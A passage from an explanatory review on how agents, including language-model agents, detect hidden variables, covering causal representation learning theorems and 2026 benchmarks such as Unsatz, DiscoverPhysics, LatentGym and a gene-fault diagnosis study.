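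| Add a memory of the last run | Predictions do not improve | Predictions improve: 0.58 after a slip, 0.28 after a clean run | Predictions do not improve once the robot discards data from before the change |
| Add a polish sensor | Readings do not predict slips | Readings separate the runs into slip rates of 0.7 and 0.1 | Readings do not explain the rise |
| Choose the speed at random and compare with a driver who can see the floor | Both have the same slip rate | The rates differ if the driver reacts to the polish | New runs have the same rate for both, but differ from old records |
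| Gather more data of the same kind | The estimate settles and the errors remain | The estimate settles and the errors remain | The estimate moves to the new rate |

Gathering more data does not help an agent tell noise from a missing variable unless the agent also changes its model. Adding a sensor can help, but the result is conclusive only if the new readings improve the agent's predictions. If a robot sometimes slips and a new sensor doesn't help predict when, the slips may be random or the robot may need a different sensor.

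Two pairs of explanations are impossible to separate with the robot's present observations:

- **Noise and a missing variable that changes at random on every run.** If the variable leaves no trace in time and affects nothing else that the robot measures, both explanations give every possible record the same probability.
- **A changed law and a missing variable that has changed once.** A caretaker who starts to polish a dry corridor and never stops leaves the same record as a changed law. Only a return to the old slip rate would suggest a variable that comes and goes, and the robot may have to wait a long time for it. In the original corridor, a polished spell lasts more than 50 runs only about once in 200 spells. Fifty runs at the higher rate are therefore strong evidence against that pattern, but not against a condition that lasts for months.

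In both cases the robot needs what Young calls a different kind of data, such as readings from a new sensor. Astronomers got such data by looking for the planets directly. They found Neptune almost exactly where Le Verrier had predicted, but searches for Vulcan during solar eclipses, which continued until 1908, found nothing.

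## Can an agent work out what the missing variables are?

The tests for hidden causes start from a list of measured variables, such as speed, slips and squeaks. A robot with a camera instead receives thousands of pixel values, and each thing that matters, such as a closed door or a dim lamp, affects many pixels at once. Causal representation learning tries to recover these underlying variables, and the causal relations between them, from the raw data. Ni points out that an agent must first find out which variables it can distinguish from its observations before it makes sense to ask which of them causes another.

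In the standard setup, variables z = (z₁, …, zₙ) produce an observation x through a mixing function g:

x = g(z).

For the robot, z might contain its position, the brightness of the lamps and the angle of a door, and x would be the camera image. The learner sees only x. It doesn't know g, and often doesn't know how many variables z contains.

### Why one dataset does not settle the variables

Suppose the lamp brightness z₁ and the door angle z₂ vary independently and, on suitable scales, both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees to get two new variables:

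u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

These are also independent and follow bell curves with variance 1. A model built on u and v can rotate them back, apply g and predict exactly the same images as the true model. But u and v are poor variables to plan with, since closing the door changes both. Any other angle of rotation would fit equally well, and more images from the same corridor would not help the learner choose.

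Other distributions can help rule out wrong variables. If z₁ and z₂ could only be 1 or −1, u would be √2, 0 or −√2, and v would be 0 whenever u was not. A learner looking for independent variables could therefore reject u and v. According to *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), independence can be enough to identify the variables when g is linear and the variables don't follow bell curves. If g can take any form, infinitely many wrong sets of variables fit the data, even when the true ones are independent.

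*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) gives the general reason why data alone can't identify the hidden variables. Suppose a function g maps the hidden variables z to the data. For any reversible recoding ξ of the variables, g(z) = g(ξ⁻¹(ξ(z))), so a model that uses ξ(z), undoes the recoding and then applies g will fit the data as well as the true model. To rule out a recoding, the learner needs an assumption about g or z that the recoding would violate.

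### What a second environment adds

Suppose the robot also works in a second building, where the lamps vary more, so the variance of z₁ is 4 while the variance of z₂ is still 1. Brightness and door angle remain independent, but the covariance of u and v is now (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, which gives a correlation of −0.6. A learner that looks for variables that are independent in both buildings can therefore reject u and v. Only the order, scale and sign of the variables remain undetermined, which is harmless.

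This works because g is the same in both buildings. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries*, explain the general argument. How often an image occurs depends on how often its variables take those values and on how much g stretches or squeezes the space around them. If g is the same in two environments, the stretching cancels out when we subtract one log density from the other:

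log p₁(x) − log p₂(x) = log q₁(z) − log q₂(z),

where p₁ and p₂ are the densities of the images and q₁ and q₂ those of the variables. The learner can estimate the left side from images alone. The right side depends only on how the behaviour of the variables has changed.

Interventions and observations over time can provide similar constraints. If someone closes the door after one photograph and before the next, z₂ changes and z₁ doesn't, whereas u and v both change. Ni describes methods that use such before-and-after pairs when the intervention is unknown, and others that use sequences in which the variable targeted by each intervention is known.

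### A theorem for general environments

Many earlier results require each environment to change only one variable, or to cut a variable off completely from its causes, or to come with information about which environments change the same variable. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, need none of this. Their main theorem makes four assumptions:

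- The same mixing function g applies in every environment. It is smooth and invertible, so the observation determines the variables, but it can otherwise take any form.
- The variables have the same causal graph in every environment, with no cycles. Each variable is a smooth function of its direct causes plus independent noise that follows a bell curve. The function and the noise may differ between environments, and every combination of values is possible.
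- Every independence among the variables follows from the graph (the faithfulness assumption).
- The environments differ enough. The exact condition concerns the first, second and third derivatives of the variables' log density. Across environments, these must change in ways that are linearly independent, so that no change is just a combination of the others. This rules out systems in which every causal relation is a straight line in every environment.

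Under these assumptions, unlimited data determine the whole causal graph except for the names of the variables. Each recovered variable depends on its true counterpart. It may also depend on some of the true variable's direct causes, but only those that also directly cause all of the true variable's direct effects.

For example, suppose the camera shows speed, polish and wheel spin, all of which vary by degree, and the graph is speed → wheel spin ← polish. The recovered speed depends only on the true speed, and the recovered polish only on the true polish, though either may be on a distorted scale. The recovered wheel spin may be a blend of all three true values.

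The proof finds the arrows by working backwards from the final effects:

1. Fit a model that reproduces the data in every environment with as few links between variables as possible. This gives the links but not their directions.
2. Find a variable that causes none of the others. Because its noise follows a bell curve, the log density is a quadratic function of this variable with a constant curvature, so the third derivatives that involve it at least twice are zero.
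3. The variables linked to it must be its causes, so draw the arrows towards it.
4. Set it aside and repeat with the rest.

The theorem requires at least

3n + 3e + t − 2s + 1

environments, where n is the number of variables, e the number of links (counting a link between any two causes of the same effect), t the number of triangles those links form, and s the number of variables with no effects. A chain of three variables needs 14 environments, and a chain of ten needs 56. Other assumptions can reduce the number greatly. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) proves that, under its model, the number need only grow with the logarithm of the number of variables, even if each environment changes several unknown variables at once.

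Ng and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in simulations with three hidden variables, arranged either as a chain or as two causes of one effect. The method recovered the correct graph in both cases. Two of the recovered variables each matched one true variable, but the third matched less clearly because it was mixed with a cause, as the theorem allows. Ng and colleagues leave tests on real data to future work.

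### Changes that happen gradually

Environments often blend into one another. As a coat of polish wears off over weeks, the floor behaves partly like a polished floor and partly like a bare one. *TRACE* (Fan, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) treats such a state as a weighted mixture of a few basic mechanisms. Its program first learns the variables and mechanisms from examples of each mechanism on its own. It then works out the weights in new sequences, including mixtures that were not in its training data.

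In a simulation with eight hidden variables and five mechanisms, the recovered variables had an average correlation of 0.96 with the true ones, compared with 0.90 for the best earlier method. The recovered weights had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones, compared with 0.72. With a tenth of the training data, the correlation for the variables fell to 0.75, but the correlation for the weights stayed at 0.96 when three mechanisms were active.

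Fan and colleagues also tested the program on drone footage of a car turning at a junction. Its estimate of how far the turn had progressed correlated at 0.96 with a measure based on the car's direction of movement, compared with 0.24 for an earlier method that switches between fixed mechanisms. The test used a single sequence of 26 frames, and the true weights are unknown.

TRACE needs training examples labelled by mechanism, and it needs the number of mechanisms as an input. Whoever labelled the corridor runs "freshly polished" or "bare" would already have to know about the polish.

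### Variables that the observation does not show

The theorems of Ng and colleagues and of Fan and colleagues assume that g is invertible, which means that different settings of the variables always produce different observations. This assumption fails in the corridor, where the robot's camera gives the same image whether or not the floor is polished, so no function of the image can recover the polish. A method that assumes an inverse could still reproduce every image perfectly from the robot's position, the lamps and the door, so the robot would have no reason to look for another variable.

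These methods therefore find better variables for what an agent already senses, which can still fill a gap in its model. If polish left a faint sheen in the images, a robot that had never learned to represent the sheen could gain a separate variable for it. But the methods can't find a factor that no sensor registers.

Researchers have relaxed the assumption in several ways. One is to combine several types of data, each of which shows only some of the variables. Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2026) take this approach in *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing*. In their example, a patient has a brain scan, a blood test and a genetic test, and inflammation affects both the scan and the blood test. They proved that the learner can recover each variable separately, up to its scale, without interventions or multiple environments. Their proof requires,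 among other conditions, that variables shown by only one data type do not cause the shared ones, and that each data type has another with which it shares no structure.

However, each type of data must fully reveal every variable that affects it. Adding a microphone wouldn't meet this requirement, because the wheels sometimes squeak on a dry floor too, so the sound doesn't settle whether the floor was polished.

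Kim, Nam and colleagues consider a case where sensors already measure some of the variables behind the images, such as the joint angles of a robot arm. Knowing these can help separate the rest into groups. But the method still assumes an invertible g and needs the full causal graph in advance, including a place for each unseen variable.

Earlier observations can also make up for what the present one lacks, as they did for the hidden velocities in Mysore's cart-and-pole task. Fan and colleagues mention CaRiNG, a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues that uses this idea when g has no inverse. In their own test on images of a cart and pole, Fan and colleagues scored only the cart's position and the pole's angle, which are visible in a single frame, and left out both velocities.

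### Recovering a yes-or-no variable from noisy traces

The polish has only two values, which makes it easier to recover. Zhang and colleagues proved that a learner can recover hidden yes-or-no variables from a single dataset without assuming that the measurements reveal them exactly. Each hidden variable must affect at least three measurements, and K hidden variables require at least 2K + 1 measurements. The measurements affected by one hidden variable may not include all those affected by another. The measurements must also be independent once the hidden variables are known. The result holds for all but exceptional parameter values, and the directions of some arrows between the hidden variables may remain unknown.

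The learner needs three measurements because two provide too few numbers to determine the model's unknowns. Suppose the robot records only whether it slipped and whether its wheels squeaked. The four possible results have frequencies that add up to 1, so the data provide three independent numbers. A model that includes floor polish has five unknowns: how often the floor is polished, and the slip rate and squeak rate for each floor condition. If the robot also records whether it took unusually long to brake, the data provide seven independent numbers and the model has seven unknowns. In almost all cases, the model then has only one solution, apart from swapping the names of the two floor conditions.

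If the floor keeps its condition for a while, successive runs can replace the extra sensors. Suppose the robot assumes that some two-valued condition affects its slips, and that only the condition's present value affects its next one. It can then work out the details from a long record of fast runs:

1. Compare neighbouring runs. Two runs in a row both end in a slip 0.4 × 0.58 = 23.2% of the time, which is 7.2 percentage points more than if they were unrelated. For runs that are two apart, the excess is 5.76 points.
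2. Find how long the condition lasts and how much it matters. The excess shrinks by a factor of 0.8 with each extra run. Dividing 0.072 by 0.8 gives 0.09, the part of the variance in slips that the condition explains.
3. Count how often three slips occur in a row. If the condition is present half the time, the two slip rates must lie √0.09 = 0.3 above and below the average of 0.4, and three slips in a row should occur 14% of the time. If it is present on only a fifth of runs, the rates must be 1 and 0.25, and the figure is 17%.

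The robot's record would fit the first case. The robot would therefore infer slip rates of 0.7 and 0.1, and a floor condition that stays the same from one run to the next with probability 0.9, even without a sensor for polish. Like the other tests based on the order of events, this method would fail if the floor's condition changed at random on every run.

The robot still wouldn't know that the condition is polish, so a person or a language model would have to suggest what to check.

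### Choosing the number of variables

Most of these theorems assume the number of variables is known. In practice, Ng and colleagues suggest trying several numbers and choosing one by how well the models fit the data. In their simulations with three hidden variables, models with only one or two fit poorly.

Other researchers rely on what they already know about the data. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) used models with four variables for two simulated datasets, to match the known number. For a third dataset with six known factors, it used twelve, to imitate a case where the number is unknown. The paper chose its other settings by comparing results with the true variables, and it describes choosing a model without access to them as an open problem.

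Assuming the wrong number of hidden common causes can also lead to wrong causal conclusions. *Identification of Causal Direction under an Arbitrary Number of Latent Confounders* (2025) varied both the true and the assumed number from zero to four. Its method was generally best at telling cause from effect when the two numbers matched.

Whether an agent adds a missing variable also depends on what its model has to fit. A robot that chose the number of variables by how well they reproduced its camera images would never add one for polish, because polish doesn't change the images. If it chose the number by how well it predicted slips from its past runs, it would have a reason to add one.

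### An agent that groups objects by hidden properties

Eva, Ried and colleagues (2022), in *How a Minimal Learning Agent can Infer the Existence of Unobserved Variables*, built a small learning agent that forms its own equivalents of physical properties. It experiments on 27 objects, identified to it only by the numbers 1 to 27. The objects cover every combination of three masses, three sizes and three electric charges. The agent can do six experiments, two for each property. For example, an object's mass determines both its reading on a scale and what happens when something hits it.

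On each round, the agent receives an object, chooses an experiment and predicts one of its three possible outcomes. It makes these choices by a random walk through a network with three layers. The first layer has a node for each object, the middle layer has nine nodes with no initial meaning, and the last layer has a node for each of the 18 predictions. If the prediction is correct, the agent strengthens the two links it used, so it is more likely to follow them again. Once it has settled on a prediction for an object in one experiment, it counts that experiment as boring and moves on to others.

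After five million rounds, the agent's predictions were right at least 90% of the time. That alone doesn't show that it had found the properties, because a simpler agent with no middle layer reached about 90% in 10,000 rounds by memorising the answer for each object and experiment.

Eva and colleagues therefore examined the middle layer in two ways. First, they looked for sets of nodes in which each object had a strong link to exactly one node. Such a set behaves like a variable, with one node for each value. Second, they checked which experiments relied on the same nodes. Across 20 agents, the second analysis gave an average of 3.00 variables, with 2.05 experiments and 2.73 values per variable. The first analysis gave an average of 3.03 values per variable. These averages are close to the true numbers of three properties, with two experiments and three values each.

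They also withheld feedback on one combination of object and experiment throughout training. The agents with a middle layer predicted its outcome correctly 69% of the time, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between agents. The simpler agents did no better than chance (one in three). An agent that has never weighed object 5 can still use what it learned from hitting that object, if both experiments rely on the same node for "heavy".

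The setup made the task easier in several ways. Eva and colleagues set the number of middle nodes to nine, the number of properties times the number of values. In preliminary tests, fewer nodes made it much harder for the agent to form the variables, while extra nodes only slowed learning slightly. Each experiment depended on just one property and always gave the same result for the same object. Training took longer as the number of properties grew, from 500,000 rounds for two to 100 million for five.

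Most importantly, an object's number determines the result of every experiment, so the agent never lacks information. It learns a better way to organise objects it can already tell apart. In a building with 27 numbered corridors, each with a permanent floor finish, the robot could learn to group corridors in the same way. But if a corridor is polished only some of the time, the robot can't predict the floor's condition from the corridor's number.

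### Whether learned variables lead to safer actions

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested whether a causal model helps an agent foresee the effects of its actions. The agent simulates each possible action three steps ahead and rejects those it expects to be unsafe. The causal model has a separate small network for each variable and learns which variables affect which. Madapathi compared it with three ordinary models that predict all the variables together, using seven simulated systems with 10 or 20 variables.

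The table shows how often agents chose unsafe actions, scaled so that an agent that plans with the system's true laws scores 0 and one that assumes its actions change nothing scores 1. The actions set either one variable, as in training, or two at once, which never happened in training. The last row gives the best result for any ordinary model that has the correct direct effects of actions built in.

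| Model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, using the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Causal, using learned variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Best ordinary model | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

When it used the observed variables, the causal model did best, although its lead for familiar actions in the smaller systems (0.25 against 0.31) was within the noise. It also predicted the effects of actions more accurately than the ordinary models in all 396 comparisons. When it had to learn its own variables, it did worse than all the ordinary models.

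Madapathi attributes the failure to a mismatch between actions and learned variables. The model simulated setting the third observed variable by setting its third learned variable, but nothing in training had made the two correspond. This is another instance of the rotation problem. For example, a robot whose model contained u and v might simulate closing the door by setting v alone, which would also change the predicted brightness of the lamps.

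When Madapathi applied the actions directly to the predicted observations, the score improved from 0.68 to 0.34. Another version of the model, using learned variables, scored 0.20 for familiar actions in the smaller systems, the best result of any learned model there. This version had no penalty on the number of causal links, and its training data also showed what would have happened under a different action.

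The study replaces an earlier version, which reported that the causal model reduced unsafe actions 36-fold. Madapathi withdrew that claim after finding that the original model had learned no causal links. The new tests still favour the causal model, because the simulated systems follow the kind of laws it assumes and the agent knows which variables its actions set. The agent also observes every variable, with some noise, so the study doesn't test what happens when one is missing.

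## Do language-model agents notice hidden variables?

Unlike the methods described so far, a language model already has a large stock of concepts. Its training text mentions floor polish, so if it controlled the delivery robot, it could suggest polish as a cause after a few slips. But it might never look for a cause, or it might suggest polish and still predict the slips badly.

In 2026 several groups tested these abilities on simulated systems with unfamiliar laws. Agents that knew a hidden variable was possible often found one, but they seldom worked out how it behaved. Agents without such a hint usually used only the variables they could see.

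### Buying experiments in Unsatz

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *UNSATZ*, generated 80 simulated systems, which they call worlds, in 20 domains such as ecology, mechanics and chemical kinetics. Most of the worlds change over time according to three sets of equations:

ẋ = f(x, z, u), ż = g(x, z, u), y = h(x, z) + noise.

A dot means the rate of change. The agent can set or disturb the states x and choose the inputs u, but it sees only the measurements y. The latent states z are hidden variables, which no instrument measures. The agent has to find f, g and h without knowing how many latent states there are, if any.

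The agent buys experiments with a fixed budget. The table lists their prices in one ecology world, where the budget was 243 units.

| Experiment | What it does | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Starts from the usual conditions | 2 |
| Chosen start | Starts from population sizes that the agent picks | 3 |
| Impulse | Suddenly changes one population during the run | 6 |
| Clamp | Holds one population at a fixed size for a while | 8 |
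| Changed input | Uses a different rate of nutrient feed | 10 |
| Probe | Allows a wider range of starting sizes and a run up to three times as long | 14 |
| Assay | Gives the exact value of one latent state at one moment of the latest run | 15 |

The assay is the most direct way to find a hidden variable. The agent asks for a latent state by number. If the world has two and the agent asks for the third, it gets nothing back and is still charged, but it learns that there are only two. In the corridor, an assay would be like paying an inspector who reports that "hidden condition 1" was present on the last run, without saying what the condition is.

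The agent writes its hypothesis as a short program. A tool then fits the program's coefficients to the data so far and reports how closely the program matches that data. The agent can revise and refit the program without penalty.

Ji and colleagues score only the agent's last program, on experiments the agent never saw. Some start outside the ordinary range, some involve interventions (including kinds unavailable to the agent), and some run several times longer than usual. In worlds without random behaviour, the agent succeeds if the program's average error in the worst of these three groups is less than a tenth of the system's own variation. This test catches programs that match the data without capturing the mechanism. Of the 321 failed programs that ran properly in these worlds, about half had closely matched the agent's own data.

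### Two hidden resources

In the ecology world with the prices above, the agent measures two populations. Each feeds on its own hidden resource and depletes the other's, so they compete only indirectly. The agent's instructions mention that "resource conditions may affect the dynamics", but not how many resources there are or what they do.

OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra solved this world with 18 experiments and seven assays. It used all but one unit of its budget, including 105 units for the assays. After the assays showed that there were exactly two latent states, it compared one-resource and two-resource programs as more data came in. Its final program had an error of 0.091, just below the limit of 0.1.

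Even so, the program did not get the causes quite right, since it has both populations depleting both resources. A program passes if it predicts well, which it can do with the wrong structure. Of the 230 programs that passed across all agents and worlds, 25 had the wrong number of latent states.

An agent can also use latent states for the wrong purpose. In another ecology world, one of the three recorded signals was a delayed copy of a population. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash submitted four programs for this world, and every latent state in them helped to reproduce the copy; none represented a resource. Between the first program and the last, the error on DeepSeek's own data fell by 76%, but the error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. At low feed rates, the revised equation let one population grow without limit once it passed a certain size. The population never reached that size in DeepSeek's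 runs at those rates.

### Why worlds with latent states were harder

Ji and colleagues tested nine language models, once in each world.

| Agent | Solved without latent states (of 45) | Solved with latent states (of 35) | Total (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 | 13 | 38 |
| Each of the other seven | 15 or fewer | 10 or fewer | 17 to 24 |

The gap is wider among worlds that change over time without randomness. This comparison leaves out the networks, a group of worlds that are hard even though the agent can measure every part of them. In the remaining worlds, the nine agents succeeded in 71% of attempts when there were no latent states and 23% when there was at least one. With two or three latent states, they succeeded in 12%.

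Judging by these figures, agents seem to fail because they can't see the latent states. To check this, Ji and colleagues gave four of the agents 18 of these worlds again, adding only an instrument for every latent state. The agents succeeded in 17 of 72 attempts, up from 8. GPT 6 Astra solved nine worlds instead of five, Claude Fable 5.1 six instead of three, and DeepSeek two instead of none, while Gemini 3.8 Flash still solved none.

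Making the latent states visible therefore doubled the number of successes, but only to 24% of episodes. The same four agents succeeded in 75% of episodes in worlds that never had latent states. Most of the difference between the two kinds of world must come from something else about the worlds with latent states, such as harder equations.

### The right number of hidden variables

The most important result for detecting missing variables comes from the original version of those 18 worlds, where the latent states were hidden. All nine agents tried each world, for a total of 162 episodes:

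- In 122 episodes, the agent bought at least one assay.
- In 76, it asked for a latent state beyond the last one, and so could learn exactly how many there were.
- In 69, its final program had the right number of latent states.
- In 19, it solved the world.

Programs with the right number succeeded about as often as the others, in 8 of 69 episodes compared with 11 of 93 (both 12%).

For example, suppose the corridor robot's model correctly includes one hidden condition with two values, but assumes that the condition changes at random on every run. The model then predicts a slip with probability 0.4 after every fast run, just as it would without the hidden condition. To predict slips more accurately, it also has to learn that the condition tends to persist.

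The same problem arises when no variables are hidden. In one twelve-node network, GPT 6 Astra and DeepSeek both found all 16 arrows of the true causal graph. GPT 6 Astra modeled the relationships between nodes as curves and had an error of 0.094, while DeepSeek modeled them as straight lines and had an error of 0.97.

In most failed episodes, the agent had collected good enough data. Ji and colleagues took the true program for each world, removed its coefficients and refitted it to the experiments the agent had run. The refitted program passed the hidden tests in 268 of the 490 failed episodes. In another 180, it passed only when the fit started from the true coefficients, so finding the right coefficients would have been a problem even with the right form of program. In the remaining 42, the experiments were not enough to determine the answer.

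Swapping data between agents led to the same conclusion. GPT 6 Astra's programs passed in 193 of 210 cases when refitted to data from agents that had failed in the same worlds. The failed agents' programs passed in only 11 of 197 cases when refitted to GPT 6 Astra's data.

Unsatz does not test whether an agent would notice a hidden variable unprompted, because it prompts the agent to look for one. The instructions explain how to declare a latent state in a program, and the price list includes assays even in some worlds that have no latent states.

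Agents can also make little use of general knowledge in these worlds, because the signals have names such as y1 and y2 and a random process generated the equations. In a real corridor, a language model could use what it has read about floors. Ji and colleagues cite COAT, a 2024 method that uses language models' general knowledge to propose causal variables from unstructured data.

### Particles that nobody mentioned

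*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gave agents less of a hint. The agents studied moving particles in 22 simulated worlds. Their instructions warned that the laws of physics might differ from ours, but did not say that some worlds contained hidden types of particle. Each agent had up to 16 rounds to release test particles and record their paths. It then submitted a written explanation and a program that predicted the motion. Another language model graded the explanation against a rubric written by experts.

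To pass a world, an agent needed both accurate predictions and a good explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% within five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22% on a single attempt and 36% within five.

In the dark matter world, 20 visible particles and 10 invisible ones pulled on the agent's test particles. Neither model proposed invisible particles in any run. Claude Opus 4.7 made the visible particles pull harder instead, while GPT-5.5 added a force towards the centre or gave the visible particles fixed orbits. The agents always chose a different law over an unseen body, two options that astronomers also had to choose between when they studied Uranus and Mercury.

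In another world, the agent could see all 30 background particles but not that they belonged to three types. One type pulled three times as hard as another, and the third pushed. In all ten runs, the two models gave every particle the same strength. Neither model released a test particle close to an isolated source, which would have measured that source's strength directly.

Some of these agents had evidence of the hidden structure and dismissed it. In one run in the dark matter world, Claude Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could explain, and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. In two runs in the world with three types, the model worked out that the particles had different strengths, then rejected the idea as overfitting. In the same world, GPT-5.5 fitted its law four times in a row with almost the same large error each time, but didn't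 try another kind of law.

Wiemann and colleagues analysed all 50 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 (30 runs) and GPT-5.5 (20 runs) predicted badly in the 11 public worlds. In 15 of these runs, the main problem was that the agent had not considered the right kind of law. In a separate classification of where the reasoning broke down, the agent came across a contradiction and did not act on it in eight of Claude Opus 4.7's runs and two of GPT-5.5's. Claude Opus 4.7 classified the runs, including its own, so the exact counts are uncertain.

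Agents did better at finding hidden variables in Unsatz, where they had a hint, than in the other test. The hint may not explain the difference, because the two tests also used different models, tasks and tools. A fair comparison would give the same agents the same worlds with and without a hint.

### Seeing a pattern and not using it

Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026), in *LatentGym*, made such a comparison for a simpler kind of hidden structure. They gave language models series of ten related games and varied how much the instructions revealed about what the games had in common. In one series, the player had to guess a number between 1 and 1,000 and learned after each guess whether the target was higher or lower. The target was always 592, 781 or 926. A player who halves the range each time needs up to ten guesses, but one who knows the three values needs at most two, because the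 feedback on a first guess of 781 identifies the target.

When the instructions didn't mention a pattern, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeatedly went back to halving the full range, even late in a series. An agent that acts only on stated rules cannot learn from experience that its situation has a structure those rules leave out. Mittal and colleagues point out that the models' behavior may still look reasonable, since a model should not assume unstated rules.

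A hint that there might be a pattern helped only partly. In one series, the full range was 365 to 10,365, but every target was between 1,400 and 2,400. By the tenth game, Gemini 2.5 Flash had noted that all the earlier targets were between 1,461 and 2,278, but it still opened with 5,365, the middle of the full range. In some games, models did worse with a full description of the pattern than with a weaker hint, because they applied the description too rigidly or broke the rules of the game to follow it.

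The models in these tests are no longer among the strongest. Training can also reduce the problem. Mittal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its total reward over a series of games instead of a single game. In number guessing, its total reward over ten games rose to 5.78, compared with 3.36 for a version trained on single games and 2.23 before training. The gains were smaller in kinds of game it had not trained on, where they averaged 14% over the untrained model.

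To find out what training had improved, the researchers had one version of the model play the first few number-guessing games and another take over with the full record. Reward in the later games rose by 13% to 30% when the version trained on whole series played them, and by 1% to 17% when it played the earlier games instead. In this game, training improved the model's use of evidence more than its ability to gather it.

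### Repairing a system without explaining it

An agent can also solve a problem without finding its cause. A robot that slows down in the corridor will slip less, whether it attributes the slipping to the floor or to its own tyres. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated organisms with 20 genes, three external signals and three measurable traits. Each organism had one fault, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that was always on. The agent could run about 30 experiments, in which it raised, lowered or blocked genes and switched on signals. It then had to name the fault before trying to repair the organism.

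Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but identified the fault in only 55% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also repaired all 20 but identified the fault in only 35%. All seven language models in the study were better at repair than at diagnosis. A model can often repair an organism without identifying the fault, because changing a gene further along the chain of effects can compensate for it.

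Because Gogleva and colleagues knew the true fault, they could simulate every experiment an agent might have run. In 53 of 60 organisms, the available experiments were enough to identify the fault. They then looked at the organisms where another fault would at first have looked the same as the true one, but an experiment could tell them apart. In 91% of sessions with these organisms, the agent ran at least one such experiment before giving its diagnosis, but only 30% of those diagnoses were correct.

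To find the step that failed, the researchers showed models the records of past sessions together with two possible faults. When the records listed the predicted result of each experiment under each fault, the models chose the right fault 88% to 100% of the time. When the models had to work out the predictions themselves, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%.

Suppose the robot in the corridor suspects that either floor polish or a worn tyre made it slip, and it tries a fast run on carpet. To learn from the result, it must take the same step and work out that a worn tyre could still make it slip there, while floor polish could not.

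Agents that tested the true cause in both directions, for example by raising and then lowering a gene's activity, identified it 71% of the time. Those that tested it in only one direction succeeded 4% of the time, and those that never tested it always failed. This doesn't prove that testing in both directions helps, because an agent that already suspects the right gene is more likely to test it thoroughly.

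These agents had an easier task than a robot with no concept of polish, because they knew there was a fault, and it always lay in a gene or signal on their list. They still diagnosed it poorly, which suggests that adding the missing variable to an agent's model would not be enough, since the agent would still have to work out what that variable predicts.

A larger audit, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), found similar problems. It ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas, from molecular simulation to working out the layout of a hidden circuit, and used a language model to label the steps in their reasoning. Agents gathered evidence and then ignored it in 68% of runs, and revised a belief because a result contradicted it in 26%. Some of the ignored evidence may not have mattered. The rate of ignoring evidence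 was highest (82%) in tasks that mainly required following a procedure, and lower (60%) in tasks that required testing hypotheses. The audit used older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B).

### Keeping several causal models at once

Ríos-García and colleagues concluded that changing the software around a language model would not be enough to fix its reasoning. In their analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of surrounding software accounted for only 1.5%. But they compared only two general-purpose software designs, and a more specialised design has since made a large difference.

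Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, had a language model keep several rival causal models instead of a single running line of thought. Each model has its own causal graph, equations and hidden variables. The agent repeats five steps:

1. For each rival model, infer the values of the hidden variables that best explain the data so far.
2. Choose the experiment on which the models' predictions differ most, and record each prediction before running it.
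3. Compare the result with the predictions, and describe in words what each model got wrong.
4. Revise each model as little as possible. The agent can change a coefficient or an equation, add or remove an arrow, or add or remove a hidden variable. It changes the arrows or the hidden variables only if smaller changes are not enough.
5. Check each revised model against all earlier results, and discard any that contradict them.

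Recording the predictions first makes it harder for the agent to explain away a bad result. The fourth step gives it an explicit way to add a missing variable.

On DiscoverPhysics, EvoSCM raised GPT-5.5's single-attempt pass rate from 7% to 56% and its pass rate within five attempts from 27% to 64%. The 7% baseline is well below the 22% that Wiemann and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5, so comparisons within the EvoSCM study are safer than comparisons between the two studies.

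The next table shows how the average explanation score changed when the researchers removed parts of the method. GPT-5.5 without EvoSCM scored 52%.

| Version of EvoSCM | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Full method, with six rival models | 75% |
| Free rewriting instead of a fixed set of revisions | 71% |
| One model instead of six | 63% |
| Hypotheses in ordinary prose instead of causal models | 48% |
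| Experiments chosen at random | 47% |

Most of the benefit came from writing the hypotheses as causal models and choosing experiments that could distinguish between them. This fits Gogleva and colleagues' finding that agents struggle to work out what rival explanations predict. The fixed set of revisions, which includes adding a hidden variable, helped least. These averages don't show whether EvoSCM found the invisible particles in the dark matter world.

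### Unstated rules in ARC-AGI-3

AI models improved very quickly during 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, another test of learning by experiment. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the test launched in March, people could solve every game and leading AI models scored below 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

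These scores are strong evidence that the best models can now work out unstated rules. Both models are newer than any Ji and colleagues tested, so the Unsatz results may already understate what agents can do.

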